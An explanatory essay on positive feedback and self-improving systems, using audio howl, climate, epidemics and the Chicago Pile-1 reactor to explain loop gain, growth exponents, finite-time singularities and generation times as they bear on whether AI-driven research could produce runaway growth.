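# Positive feedback in self-improving systems: why change can run away, and whether AI will

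## What is a positive feedback loop, and when is a system self-improving?

A positive feedback loop is a chain of cause and effect in which a change in some quantity causes that quantity to change further in the same direction. In a negative feedback loop, the change causes effects that counteract it. "Positive" and "negative" refer only to the direction of the effect, so positive feedback can wreck a machine that negative feedback could keep running. Physicists apply the idea to the number of neutrons in a reactor, biologists to the length of a bird's tail, and economists to the market share of a technical standard.

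Devices that work by negative feedback are very old. Roe (2009), in *Feedbacks, Timescales, and Seeing Red*, a review of feedback analysis for earth scientists, mentions the float valves of Greek and Roman water clocks and the governors that have kept millstones the right distance apart since the seventeenth century. The abstract concept dates only from 1927, when the engineer Harold Black was looking for a way to cancel distortion in telephone relay systems. His patent took more than nine years, and he later complained that the application was treated like one for a perpetual motion machine.

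### Loop gain

The howl of a public address system is an everyday example of positive feedback. A microphone picks up a voice, an amplifier strengthens the signal, and a loudspeaker plays it into the room. Some of that sound bounces back to the microphone, so more sound from the loudspeaker means more sound at the microphone, which in turn means more sound from the loudspeaker. A technician who turns the amplifier down whenever the room gets too loud creates a negative loop through the same equipment, because extra loudness now leads to less amplification.

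Whether the system howls depends on its loop gain, g, the fraction of a disturbance that comes back after one trip round the loop. The loop gain is the product of the factors by which each stage strengthens or weakens the signal. If the amplifier and loudspeaker make a sound 10 times stronger, and a twentieth of that sound gets back to the microphone, then g is 10 × 1/20, or 0.5.

Suppose someone coughs, and the cough reaches the microphone with a strength of 1. After one trip it comes back with strength g, after two trips with g², and so on. The total is

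1 + g + g² + g³ + … = 1/(1 − g)

The formula follows from the fact that everything after the first term is the whole series multiplied by g. If the total is S, then S = 1 + gS, so S = 1/(1 − g). This derivation is valid only if S is finite, which requires each return to be weaker than the one before.

| Loop gain g | Total from a push of 1 | Trips until the returning push falls below 1 per cent |
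|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (negative feedback) | 0.67 | 7 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 7 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 459 |
| 1 | no finite total; grows by 1 each trip | never |
| 1.1 | no finite total; the returning push doubles about every 7 trips | never |

When g is above 1, the formula still produces a number (−10 at g = 1.1), but it is meaningless. Roe calls the result undefined for g of 1 or more, because the derivation assumes that the system settles, and it no longer does.

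So positive feedback can be present and still die out. Roe describes the belief that positive feedback always leads to a runaway as a fairly common misconception. Nearly all public address systems, for example, have some positive feedback, and most of them don't howl. *Fifty Years of Acoustic Feedback Control* (van Waterschoot and Moonen, 2011), a survey of methods for preventing howl, recommends a safety margin of 2 to 3 decibels below the point of instability, which in the table's terms is a loop gain of roughly 0.7 to 0.8. At gains closer to 1, the audience starts to hear ringing, which is the series above fading slowly.

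One part of a system can run away even when the system's average loop gain is too low for that. In acoustic feedback, the returning sound partly cancels the sound already at the microphone unless the two are in step, and both the timing and the strength of the return vary with pitch. Van Waterschoot and Moonen report that a typical room has a peak in its response about every 10 hertz, and that a peak can be as much as 10 decibels above the average. At a 10-decibel peak, the return is about three times the average, so a system with an average loop gain of only 0.32 can howl at one pitch while every other pitch dies away.

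Some engineers have deliberately run systems just below the point where feedback runs away. *The Concept of Feedback*, a university teaching page on amplifiers, notes that designers almost always want negative feedback, but that regenerative radio receivers used positive feedback. They fed part of a weak signal back to strengthen it. To multiply a signal a thousandfold this way, a receiver has to run at g = 0.999, where a drift of one part in a thousand is enough to make it oscillate.

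### How small differences in strength become large ones

The curve 1/(1 − g) is nearly flat when g is small and very steep when g is near 1. Raising g from 0.1 to 0.2 increases the total from 1.11 to 1.25. Raising g by the same amount, from 0.89 to 0.99, increases the total from about 9 to 100.

Climate projections show the effect of this steepness. If the world's carbon dioxide doubled and nothing else responded, the planet would warm by about 1.2 °C. But warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps heat, and melting ice uncovers darker ground. Roe puts the combined loop gain in climate models at about 0.65, with a standard deviation of 0.13. The central value gives a warming of 1.2/(1 − 0.65), or 3.4 °C. One standard deviation lower gives 2.5 °C and one higher gives 5.5 °C. A symmetrical error in the loop gain therefore produces an asymmetrical error in the warming, more than twice as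 wide on the upper side as on the lower. The feedback is strongly positive but still converges over this whole range.

(The vocabulary differs from field to field. Roe calls g the feedback factor and keeps the word "gain" for the total, 1/(1 − g), while some climate papers use the two terms the other way round.)

When several loops act on the same quantity, their combined loop gain is the sum of their individual gains, but the amounts by which they amplify a disturbance don't simply add. In Roe's example, one loop has a gain of 1/3 and alone would multiply a disturbance by 1.5, while another has a gain of 1/2 and alone would double it. Together they multiply it by 6, because each loop also amplifies what the other sends back. Two loops with gains of 0.5 can therefore each be safe alone but have a combined gain of 1.

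A loop gain also depends on what the analyst counts as part of the system. The loop in the public address system looks weaker when measured with the technician's hand on the dial than with the technician out of the room. Roe warns that feedback strengths calculated against different baselines cannot be compared directly. Two people can disagree about a feedback's strength simply because one holds something fixed that the other lets vary.

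### Strength, generation time and ceiling

Loop gain determines whether a disturbance grows, but how fast it grows also depends on the generation time, which is the time one trip round the loop takes. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) borrows this term from the study of populations, epidemics and nuclear chain reactions, and illustrates it with a microphone 30 metres from its loudspeaker. Sound takes about a tenth of a second to travel that far, so the volume rises in steps of a tenth of a second. With a loop gain of 1.1, it doubles in about 0.7 seconds. Moving the microphone to 3 metres, and turning the amplifier down to keep the loop gain at 1.1, cuts the doubling time to a tenth of that.

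The amplifier's maximum output limits how far the sound can grow. As the sound nears that limit, extra input produces less and less extra output, until the effective loop gain falls to exactly 1 and the howl holds steady. Nave points out in *Positive Feedback*, a page of the physics reference HyperPhysics, that the final level of such a circuit does not depend on the input. A whisper and a shout end in the same howl.

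Runaway is growth that the loop itself sustains, moving the system further and further from its starting point until something outside the loop stops it. Every real runaway has a limit. If the growth in a model never stops, the model has left out the process that would stop it, as Roe says of the climate case. The existence of a limit is not reassuring by itself, because the limit may be just above the starting point or a million times higher, so we need to ask where it is.

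### Amplifying a quantity and improving an ability

After ten seconds of audio feedback, the sound is much louder, but the amplifier is no better at amplifying. Roe stresses that the same is true of the climate, where adding a feedback changes how much heating there is but not how much the planet warms for each unit of heating. Similar loops lengthen tails over the generations when females prefer long tails, and bring users to a product because it already has many. These systems amplify themselves, sometimes spectacularly, but only a quantity such as a length or a share grows, and the systems themselves don't improve.

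A workshop can use a lathe, a machine that shapes metal by turning it against a cutting tool, to make parts for a second, identical lathe, then use both to make two more. The number of lathes doubles each round, but the hundredth is only as good as the first. The workshop can instead use its lathe to cut a screw slightly more accurate than the lathe's own, fit that screw in the next lathe, and use that lathe to cut a better one still. Each round then leaves the workshop more able to make the next improvement. Only a workshop that does this is self-improving in the strict sense. The most important example of self-improvement is knowledge that helps people find more knowledge.

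Douglas Engelbart, a pioneer of interactive computing, built a theory of organisations on this distinction. *Improving Our Ability to Improve* (Engelbart, 2003) separates an organisation's main work (A) from the effort to do that work better (B) and the effort to get better at improving (C). In a hospital, A would be treating patients, B would be revising the treatment procedures, and C would be finding quicker ways to test a revised procedure. Engelbart argued that the returns to B fall off beyond some point, whereas a gain at C multiplies the output of B, which multiplies the output of A. He called the result a kind of compound return.

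The argument is plausible, but it was a plea for investment and did not measure the compound return. It also doesn't establish that there is a loop. If C only acts on B and B only acts on A, the result is one large gain that then stops. For a loop, the hospital's better treatment must also produce money, data or insight that makes the work at C more effective. Whether it does, and how much of the gain returns to C, is again a question about g.

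It is also not enough for a system to work on itself. A compiler is a program that translates other programs into machine instructions, and a good one makes them run faster. Since the compiler is itself a program, its makers can run it on its own code. This produces a faster compiler, but it uses the same techniques as before and is no better at finding improvements, so running it on its own code again usually gives no further speedup.

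LessWrong's *Recursive Self-Improvement*, an entry on a forum where much of the debate about AI takes place, uses the strict sense of self-improvement, in which a system improves its own ability to make improvements. The entry also claims that each step will yield exponentially more than the last, but a system can fit this definition while its improvements shrink. For example, a discovery might make a group of researchers 10 per cent more productive. Their extra productivity might lead to a further discovery worth 5 per cent, and that one to another worth 2.5 per cent. If each improvement continues to produce another half as large, which is a loop gain of 0.5, the total levels off at about 20 per cent. The improvements shrink even faster if good ideas get harder to find as the easy ones run out.

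Self-improvement can change a loop's strength, generation time and ceiling. A public address system's loop gain stays the same from trip to trip until the system nears its ceiling. But when a research group gets better at research, each discovery may lead to more new discoveries than the last one did, come sooner, or open up a field that was closed to the group before. Each discovery may also lead to fewer new ones. The pace of progress then depends on the level already reached, and the growth exponent, p, is a single number that describes this dependence. Most real systems combine the two kinds of loop. An economy grows both by building more of the machines it has and by inventing better ones, and growth figures alone do not separate the two.

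Knowing that a loop exists, even a self-improving one, is therefore not enough to predict how fast things will change. Physicists, biologists and economists have long offered answers to the question of when such loops produce extreme rates of change and when they fade or settle into steady growth. The question is now a practical one for AI that helps to build better AI.

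## When does feedback make growth slow down, stay steady or explode?

The growth exponent comes from a short equation that economists, epidemiologists and population biologists all use:

dA/dt = k·A^p

Here A is the size of whatever is growing, such as a population or a stock of knowledge, and dA/dt is its speed of growth, or how much it gains per unit of time. The constant k sets the overall pace. Doubling A multiplies the speed by 2^p, so the exponent p determines how strongly speed depends on size. When p = 1, doubling the size doubles the yearly gain, so the percentage growth rate stays constant. When p is below 1, doubling the size less than doubles the yearly gain, so the percentage rate falls as the system grows. When p is above 1, the percentage rate rises with size.

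### Three kinds of growth

The equation is easy to solve because, for any p other than 1, the quantity A^(1−p) changes at a constant speed of (1−p)·k. Working back from that straight line gives the size at time t, starting from A₀:

A(t) = [A₀^(1−p) + (1−p)·k·t]^(1/(1−p))

If p is at least 0 but below 1, the bracket grows steadily and A grows as a power of time. At p = 0.5, A eventually grows roughly in proportion to t². If p is above 1, then 1−p is negative, so the bracket shrinks and reaches zero at a finite time. Because the outer power is also negative, A goes to infinity as the bracket approaches zero. At p = 1 the formula doesn't work, and the solution is the exponential A₀·e^(kt).

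Suppose three systems start at A = 1 and initially grow at a rate of 10 per cent a year, so k = 0.1.

| | p = 0.5 | p = 1 | p = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size after t years | (1 + 0.05t)² | e^(0.1t) | 1/(1 − 0.05t)² |
| After 10 years | 2.25 | 2.7 | 4 |
| After 19 years | 3.8 | 6.7 | 400 |
| Growth rate in year 19 | 5% a year | 10% a year | 200% a year |
| Time for first, second and third doubling (years) | 8.3, 11.7, 16.6 | 6.9, 6.9, 6.9 | 5.9, 4.1, 2.9 |

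After ten years the three still look like variations on the same thing. In year 20 the third reaches infinity.

The doubling times show how that can happen. Each doubling takes 2^(1−p) times as long as the one before, which is 1.41 times as long at p = 0.5 and 0.71 times as long at p = 1.5. At p = 1.5, the doubling times are 5.9 years, 4.1 years, 2.9 years and so on, shrinking just as the returning sound does in a public address system with a loop gain of 0.71. Because they shrink by a constant factor, they add up to a finite total, so infinitely many doublings fit into 20 years.

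Johansen and Sornette (2001), in *Finite-time singularity in the dynamics of the world population*, point out that the equation eventually reaches infinity if p is even slightly above 1. The time this takes is 1 divided by the product of (p − 1) and the initial growth rate. If growth starts at 10 per cent a year, that is 100 years at p = 1.1 and 1,000 years at p = 1.01.

### Growing is one threshold, accelerating is another

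Loop gain and the growth exponent both have a threshold at 1, so the two thresholds are easy to confuse. A loop gain above 1 is enough for growth, but the percentage growth rate rises with size only when the growth exponent is above 1. Assuming that k is positive in the equation above amounts to assuming that the loop gain is above 1. In an animal population with p = 1, for example, k is the birth rate minus the death rate, so it is negative if the animals don't replace themselves.

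Epidemics show the difference well because epidemiologists measure both numbers. An epidemic's loop gain is its reproduction number, the average number of people each patient infects. For the first month of COVID-19 in Colombia, *An investigation of spatial-temporal patterns and predictions of the coronavirus 2019 pandemic* estimates a reproduction number of about 1.3 and a growth exponent of about 0.64. The disease was spreading, but its percentage growth rate fell as cases accumulated.

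This combination is common. *Is it growing exponentially fast?* (Chowell and Viboud, 2016) reports values of p above 0.85 for plague in Bombay in 1905 and influenza in San Francisco in 1918, but only about 0.4 for foot-and-mouth disease on farms in Uruguay. For Ebola in West Africa, the average across districts was about 0.6, with some districts near 0.1 and others near 1. A constant reproduction number above 1 produces exponential growth. When p is below 1, the reproduction number falls towards 1, perhaps because people become more careful or because patients mostly meet others who have already caught the disease.

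A population can also die out even though its growth rate rises with its size. Ecologists speak of the Allee effect when animals do better in larger numbers, for example because they find mates more easily. If such a population is very sparse, its growth rate may still be below zero, and it then dies out before it can become large enough to grow.

p can exceed 1 only if growth makes the loop stronger or its rounds shorter. In an epidemic, each patient would have to infect more people, or infect them sooner, just because more people were already ill. That seldom makes sense, which is partly why *Power law behaviour in the saturation regime of fatality curves*, a study of COVID-19 deaths, excludes exponents above 1.

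But two loops that strengthen each other can produce an exponent above 1, even if neither would alone. Hüsler and Sornette (2011), in *Evidence for super-exponentially accelerating atmospheric carbon dioxide growth*, model a population that improves technology, which in turn helps the population grow. The population grows exponentially if technology is fixed, and technology grows exponentially or more slowly if the population is fixed. When both can change, both reach infinity at the same finite date.

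A simpler version shows why. Suppose A and B start equal, and the percentage growth rate of each is proportional to the size of the other, so dA/dt = k·A·B and dB/dt = k·A·B. If B stays fixed, A grows exponentially. If both vary, they remain equal, so dA/dt = k·A² and p = 2. An analyst who measures either loop while holding the other fixed will get an exponent of 1 and miss that growth explodes when both vary.

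### When does a model reach infinity?

Nothing obliges a real system to follow a power of A. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord therefore considers the general case

dA/dt = f(A)

where f can be any function that stays positive. When the system has size A, it gains f(A) per year, so a small further gain dA takes dA/f(A) years. Adding up these times for every step from the starting size to infinity gives

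t* = ∫ dA/f(A), from A₀ to ∞

If this integral is finite, the system reaches infinity at time t*, and its growth is singular. If the integral is infinite, the system never reaches infinity, however fast it grows. Ord calls this test the blow-up condition. *On Singularities in Cosmic Inflation* (2015) traces it to work that W. F. Osgood published in 1898. Ichida (2026), in *Criteria for memory-induced blow-up in distributed delay differential equations*, states as a theorem that a finite integral is both necessary and sufficient for blow-up.

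For powers of A, the integral is finite exactly when p is above 1. Within that family, all super-exponential growth is singular, which is probably why people often treat the two as the same thing. They come apart for other functions. Ord's main example is

dA/dt = k·A·log(A)

The percentage growth rate is now k·log(A), which rises without limit, so the growth is super-exponential. The logarithm of A grows exponentially, so A itself grows doubly exponentially, as the exponential of an exponential. A is still finite at every date, because the doubling times shrink roughly in the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and the sum of that series has no limit.

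The difference can be hard to see for a long time. A system that follows this equation with k = 0.1 and starts at A = 2.72, where log(A) is 1, also grows at 10 per cent a year at first. After 10 years it has grown 5.6-fold, compared with 4-fold for the system with p = 1.5, and it is still ahead after 18 years. After 19 years it has grown 295-fold and the p = 1.5 system 400-fold. At year 20 the p = 1.5 system reaches infinity, while the other has grown 595-fold. By year 30 the other has grown more than 190 million-fold.

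A rising growth rate therefore doesn't by itself show that growth is singular. In another of Ord's examples, a quantity grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third. If the pattern continues, the quantity grows roughly as e^(0.05t²), which is faster than exponential but never becomes infinite.

Growth of this intermediate kind could arise if each member of a community of researchers became slightly more productive as the community grew, with the benefit proportional to the logarithm of its size. Ord thinks that such cases arise under only a narrow range of conditions if growth is perfectly smooth, but under a much wider range if each round of feedback takes time.

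### Why measuring the exponent can't settle the outcome

Around any particular size, p is an elasticity, the percentage change in the speed of growth that results from a 1 per cent increase in size. With good records, we can estimate p for sizes a system has already passed through.

Whether a system reaches infinity in a finite time, however, depends entirely on its exponent at sizes nobody has yet observed, because it crosses any finite range in a finite time whatever the exponent is there. A system with an exponent of 1.5 up to A = 1,000 and 1 from then on never reaches infinity, but a system with an exponent of 0.5 up to 1,000 and 1.5 from then on reaches it in a finite time.

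Ord still counts a measured elasticity above 1 as evidence for singular growth and one below 1 as evidence against it. That seems right, although the inference depends on an assumption about the shape of f. A trend in the elasticity is also informative. If it has fallen from 1.5 to 1.2 as the system grew, it would be a mistake to extrapolate with a constant 1.2.

Noise in the data is a more practical problem when p is near 1. If growth starts at 10 per cent a year and p is estimated at 1.05, the model reaches infinity after 200 years. With a margin of error of 0.1 in either direction, the time could be anything from 67 years to never. Even the type of growth can be unclear from real data. Hüsler and Sornette fitted both an exponential curve and a singular curve, which reaches infinity in a finite time, to the world's population from 1970 to 2008 and could not tell which was better.

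Small errors in p matter for short forecasts too. Chowell and Viboud ran 500 simulated outbreaks with p = 0.96, fitted an exponential curve (p = 1) to the first three generations of infection, and used it to forecast the next three. The forecasts quickly went wrong. Under the equation, an outbreak that starts with one case and initially grows at 40 per cent a day reaches about 18,000 cases after 30 days if p = 0.96, and about 163,000 if p = 1.

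The exponent also depends on how we measure size. If the side of a square grows with an exponent of 2, its area grows with an exponent of 1.5. Taking the logarithm of a quantity turns exponential growth into a straight line, and can make super-exponential growth look exponential. Whether growth blows up depends less on the choice of measure, because if a quantity reaches infinity on some date, its logarithm does too.

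### What an infinity in a model means

No population or economy will become infinite, so a model that predicts one will must become inaccurate before the predicted date. It may still be very accurate earlier on.

A spinning coin, for example, rattles faster and faster as it settles on a table, then stops abruptly. Keith Moffatt of the University of Cambridge analysed a toy version called Euler's disk, and in his equations the rattling becomes infinitely fast after about 100 seconds. Physics World's *The physics of a spinning coin* reports that his theory breaks down when the disk's vertical acceleration exceeds that of gravity, and that his stopping time agreed with observation to within about 20 per cent. According to Moffatt, the real disk gets rid of the infinity within milliseconds. The objection in the study of COVID-19 deaths that a singularity is mathematically unacceptable therefore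 seems too strong, since a model can be useful for nearly 100 seconds and give an absurd result only at the end.

A model can also fail long before the singularity it predicts. Johansen and Sornette fitted singular growth to about 2,000 years of world population estimates and put the singularity at 2052, give or take 10 years. But the population's growth rate had already peaked around 1970, some 80 years earlier. Johansen and Sornette interpret the singularity as a sign of an approaching change of regime, and argue that the change had probably begun. If the trend was real, it had to change by the fitted date, but that date was a poor guide to when the change would come or what would follow.

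The rule that the model must fail has one exception, which is when the infinity comes from the choice of measure. For example, engineers measure a machine's reliability by the average time between failures, which becomes infinite if the machine stops failing. If they measured the percentage of tasks it completes correctly, the same machine would score 100. Ord compares such cases to what physicists call a coordinate singularity, an infinity that disappears when a different measure is used.

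### Adding a ceiling

Most growth runs into a shortage of something. In the nineteenth century Pierre-François Verhulst added this to the equation for exponential growth by multiplying the speed by the fraction of room still left:

dA/dt = k·A·(1 − A/K)

K is the ceiling. While A is much smaller than K, the new factor is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. The yearly gain is greatest when A reaches half of K, then shrinks towards zero as A levels off. This S-shaped curve is called the logistic curve. With a ceiling of 100 and k = 0.1, a system that starts at 1 reaches 6.3 after 19 years, compared with 6.7 without a ceiling, so someone watching it would have little reason to suspect a ceiling.

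The same factor works with other exponents. *Transmission dynamics and control of COVID-19 in Chile, March-October, 2020* uses the form dA/dt = k·A^p·(1 − A/K) for epidemics. A ceiling keeps A from becoming infinite at p = 1.5, but the exponent still determines how suddenly A climbs. With the same ceiling of 100 and the same start, going from 10 to 90 takes about 300 years at p = 0.5, 44 years at p = 1 and 7 years at p = 1.5. In year 20, when A would be infinite at p = 1.5 without a ceiling, it is about 73 with one.

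Some limits apply to how fast a system grows rather than how large it gets. Ord notes that a cap on the percentage growth rate would turn singular growth into exponential growth, while a cap on the absolute gain per year would turn it into linear growth. A system could reach a limit on its speed long before it reaches a limit on its size.

A ceiling is hard to locate from early data because it has little effect until the curve starts to bend. According to the study of COVID-19 in Chile, the estimated final size of an epidemic is sensitive to small changes in p, and the model can underestimate new cases before the curve passes its steepest point. Better evidence about a ceiling usually comes from knowing what the system will run out of, such as people who have not yet caught the disease.

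## Why does the time taken by each round matter so much?

The first nuclear reactor had a loop gain slightly above 1, and its operators controlled it by hand. They could do so because each round of the reaction took, on average, between a twentieth and a tenth of a second. If the rounds had been a thousand times shorter, with the same loop gain, the power would have doubled faster than a person can react.

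### The nuclear chain reaction

When a neutron splits a uranium nucleus, the nucleus releases two or three new neutrons. Some of these split other nuclei, while others escape or are absorbed by atoms that don't split. The number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before is called the multiplication factor, which is the reaction's loop gain, g. At g = 1 the reactor is critical, so the reaction just keeps itself going. The generation time is how long one generation of neutrons takes to produce the next.

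A team under the physicist Enrico Fermi built the first reactor, Chicago Pile-1, on a squash court at the University of Chicago in the autumn of 1942. The pile was a stack of graphite bricks, many containing lumps of uranium. A larger pile loses a smaller share of its neutrons through its surface, so g rose with every layer. During construction the team kept g below 1 with strips of cadmium, a metal that absorbs neutrons, and removed them once a day to see how close the pile was to critical.

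Uranium emits a few neutrons spontaneously, and the pile amplified them. *Experimental Production of a Divergent Chain Reaction* (Fermi, 1952) lists the neutron activity at the centre as 42 counts a minute at 15 layers, 1,940 at 47 layers and 12,400 at 54 layers. Part of the increase came from the pile's size. After allowing for that, the team plotted a quantity that would fall to zero where the amplification became infinite. Extrapolating the plot to zero gave about the 56th layer, so they knew where the runaway would begin before they got there. They stopped at the 57th layer.

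The team first ran the pile on 2 December 1942. With all the cadmium out, g was about 1.0006, and the intensity doubled roughly every minute. The first run reached about half a watt before the automatic safety rods went in, according to Smyth's *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes*, the US government's official account of the atomic bomb project. Ten days later the team raised the power to 200 watts and stopped there because of the radiation in and around the building.

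Holding the power steady was easy. An operator pulled the last strip out, waited a few minutes for the power to rise, and pushed the strip back to the critical position. After that, Fermi reports, the operator only had to move it a centimetre or two occasionally, mainly to compensate for changes in atmospheric pressure. Smyth reports that with a strip 1 centimetre beyond the critical position, the power took about four hours to double.

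### Why the pile was slow

At g = 1.0006, the power takes about 1,155 rounds to double. If that takes a minute, the average round lasts about 0.05 seconds. Most neutrons complete a round far more quickly. These are the prompt neutrons, which nuclei emit almost at the instant they split. *Prompt and Delayed Neutrons* (1993), part of a US Department of Energy training handbook, gives their generation time as 0.00001 to 0.0001 seconds in reactors that use slowed-down neutrons.

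The other neutrons are delayed. Unstable fragments of split nuclei release them as they decay, with half-lives from about a quarter of a second to nearly a minute. Physicists in Chicago had measured these neutrons by May 1942. They bombarded uranium oxide with neutrons from a particle accelerator, switched the accelerator off, and filmed the dials of a neutron counter as the count fell. Smyth reports that about 1 per cent of fission neutrons were delayed by at least a hundredth of a second, and about 0.07 per cent by as much as a minute. The handbook gives the delayed share for uranium-235 as 0.65 per cent.

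That small share has a huge effect on the average. In a worked example, DOE's *Reactor Theory (Neutron Characteristics)* (1993) takes a generation time of 0.00005 seconds for prompt neutrons and 12.5 seconds for delayed ones:

0.9935 × 0.00005 + 0.0065 × 12.5 ≈ 0.0813 seconds

Fewer than one neutron in 150 makes the average round about 1,600 times longer.

If each round multiplies the power by g, and g is close to 1, the time the power takes to grow by a factor of e (about 2.72) is

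generation time / (g − 1)

The table applies this formula to g = 1.001. Its middle row matches an example in Nave's *Control Rods for Fission Reactors*, where the power doubles in 0.693 seconds.

| Generation time | Time to grow by a factor of e | Growth in 2 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 100 seconds | 2 per cent |
| 0.001 seconds | 1 second | 7.4-fold |
| 0.0001 seconds | 0.1 seconds | 485 million-fold |

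An operator who needs two seconds to react would hardly notice the change in the first case, but in the last the reactor would destroy itself before they could react.

But the average is a good guide only while g stays close to 1. The reactor has a fast loop and a slow one, and their gains add. At g = 1.001, prompt neutrons contribute 0.9945 and delayed neutrons 0.0065. The fast loop would die out by itself, so the reaction can grow only as quickly as the delayed neutrons arrive. Once g passes about 1.0065, the fast loop has a gain above 1 and the reaction can grow without the delayed neutrons, a state engineers call prompt critical.

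A training text from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) calculates how fast a reactor's power would rise at g = 1.012 if there were no delayed neutrons and each round, or neutron generation, took 60 microseconds. The power would rise about sevenfold in a hundredth of a second and by a factor of nearly 10⁸⁷ in a second. Counting the delayed neutrons separately would roughly halve the growth rate, but the power would still rise too fast for an operator to respond. Some research reactors with specially designed fuel go prompt critical on purpose to produce a pulse.

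Raising g by less than 1 per cent, from 1.001 to 1.009, can therefore cut the time scale of the reaction from minutes to hundredths of a second, because a faster loop takes over. How far g can rise before this happens depends on the fuel. In plutonium-239 the delayed share is only 0.21 per cent, so g has to rise only about a third as far above 1.

### Growth in steps

When the loop gain g is constant, halving the generation time has the same effect on the growth rate as doubling the amount by which g exceeds 1. But *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that when growth gets faster as the system gets larger, these two changes have very different effects on whether the system can reach infinity.

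The continuous growth equation assumes a generation time of zero, so every gain, however small, immediately starts to produce further gains. Suppose instead that gains arrive once a year. A system starts at A = 1 and adds 0.1·A² each year, an exponent of 2. The table compares this system with the continuous version.

| Year | Continuous growth | Growth in yearly steps |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 1.8 |
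| 9 | 10 | 4.3 |
| 10 | infinite | 6.1 |
| 15 | no value | about 16,000 |
| 20 | no value | a number with 104 digits |

The continuous equation is a good approximation for the first few years. It becomes inaccurate when its predicted doubling time falls below a year, because the real system cannot improve again until the round ends.

The system with yearly steps never reaches infinity, because by any given date it has completed a limited number of rounds, each adding a finite amount. A steeper growth law would make the numbers larger but still finite. The numbers also stay finite if the rounds get shorter, as long as each takes at least some minimum time, such as a day, because only a limited number of rounds fit before any date. A minimum round time removes the infinity from the model, but it doesn't make the growth manageable. A number with 104 digits is as impossible in a real system as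 infinity is.

To reach infinity in a finite time, the rounds must become ever shorter. Ord states exactly how much shorter in a theorem. Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be the times the rounds take. The system reaches infinity at a finite date if, and only if, two conditions hold:

- The Zeno condition: T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … has a finite total, so that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time.
- The boundlessness condition: the gains from the rounds add up without limit.

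A system can grow without limit in a finite time only if its rounds take a finite total time and its gains add up without limit. If the total time is infinite, only finitely many rounds finish before any given date, so the system is still finite then. If the total gain is finite, the system never passes some fixed level, however many rounds it completes.

If both conditions hold, the system passes every level, however high, before the total time, t∞, has elapsed. The gains add up without limit, so for any given level, some round takes the system past it. That round ends before t∞ because infinitely many others still have to follow it.

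The Zeno condition holds only if the round times shrink fast enough to have a finite sum. Times of 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on meet it, because they add up to 2. Times of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on also approach zero, but they fail it because their sum grows without limit. The gains can be constant or even shrink, as long as their sum has no limit, so gains of 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on are enough.

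Ord compares two extreme cases. In one, the nth round takes 1/n units of time and multiplies A by 2^A. In the other, the nth round takes 1/n^1.01 units, which shrinks slightly faster, and adds only 1/n to A. The second system reaches infinity after about 100 units of time, while the first never does. But the first is much more explosive in practice. If both start at 1, then after four rounds, or about two units of time, the first has reached a number with 620 digits and the second has reached about 3.

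Real loops seldom proceed in separate steps. A reactor contains neutrons from many generations at once, and some researchers start new work while others are finishing theirs. Ord also considers an equation in which the speed of growth depends on the system's size a fixed time ago. This system can't reach infinity in a finite time either, because its growth over the next interval depends only on sizes it has already reached, which are finite. The limit comes from the delay before one gain can contribute to the next, whether or not the loop runs in separate rounds.

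### Rounds that keep getting shorter

A model by Ray Solomonoff, an early AI researcher, shows how the rounds might shrink fast enough. In Ord's simplified version, computer programs do the research that makes computers faster. Every time computers double in speed, so do the researchers, and the next doubling takes half as long. If the first doubling takes 2 years, the second takes 1 year, the third half a year, and so on:

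2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

Both conditions hold, so the speed becomes infinite after 4 years. About three weeks before the end, computers have doubled in speed six times and are still only 64 times as fast as at the start. The remaining doublings, of which there are infinitely many, all happen in those last three weeks.

With a minimum round time, computer speed would eventually grow exponentially instead of reaching infinity at a finite date. Suppose no doubling can take less than a month. The first five doublings go as before, and after 3 years and 10½ months computers are 32 times as fast. From then on their speed doubles every month, so it still increases about 4,000-fold a year.

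The original model, in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985), used continuous equations instead of separate rounds. In the model, money buys machine researchers, and computing gets cheaper at a rate proportional to the total number of researchers, human and machine. A constant human workforce alone would double the computing power a dollar buys every four years. If each year's spending could buy, at the starting price, machines equal to the whole human research community, the solution reaches infinity after 4.6 years. With a hundredth of that spending, it does so after 21.5 years. The wait is less than five times as long because computing keeps getting cheaper in the meantime.

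Solomonoff did not believe the infinity in his model, and wrote that infinities usually mean the equations are breaking down. He thought the weakest part was the assumption that computing would keep getting exponentially cheaper. He predicted growth of at least 100-fold over about 11 years, in a case with a tenth of the highest spending. The model also leaves out the possibility that research gets harder, which could stop the rounds from getting shorter.

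In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), the roboticist Hans Moravec assumed that each equal addition to knowledge multiplies computer speed by the same factor. If people add knowledge at a steady pace, speed grows exponentially. If computers add it at a rate proportional to their own speed, speed grows at a rate proportional to its square and reaches infinity in a finite time.

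Moravec also found that speeds don't have to double each round for the total time to be finite. Suppose each generation of machines does a fixed amount of work to produce the next, so a machine twice as fast finishes in half the time. If the speeds of successive generations are 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, the round times are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and their total grows without limit. If the speeds are 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, the total is finite, at about 3.3 years when the first round takes 2 years. The percentage increase in speed shrinks each round, but the machines still reach infinite speed sooner than in Solomonoff's example because their first improvement is fourfold instead of twofold.

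The exact borderline lies between these two cases. Ord says that to reach infinity, the speed of the nth generation must grow faster than n·log(n)·log(log(n)), with further logarithms added in the same way. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, found the same nested logarithms at the border between continuous equations that reach infinity and those that don't. This requirement is far weaker than regular doubling, but it applies to every future round. Machines that meet it for 20 generations and then stop getting faster never reach infinity.

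### Generation time and doubling time

The generation time is how long one round takes, while the doubling time also depends on how much the round achieves:

doubling time = generation time / log₂(growth factor per round)

A quantity that doubles every one-second round has the same doubling time as one that quadruples every two-second round. In Chicago Pile-1, a doubling took more than a thousand rounds, but in other systems a quantity can double several times in a single round.

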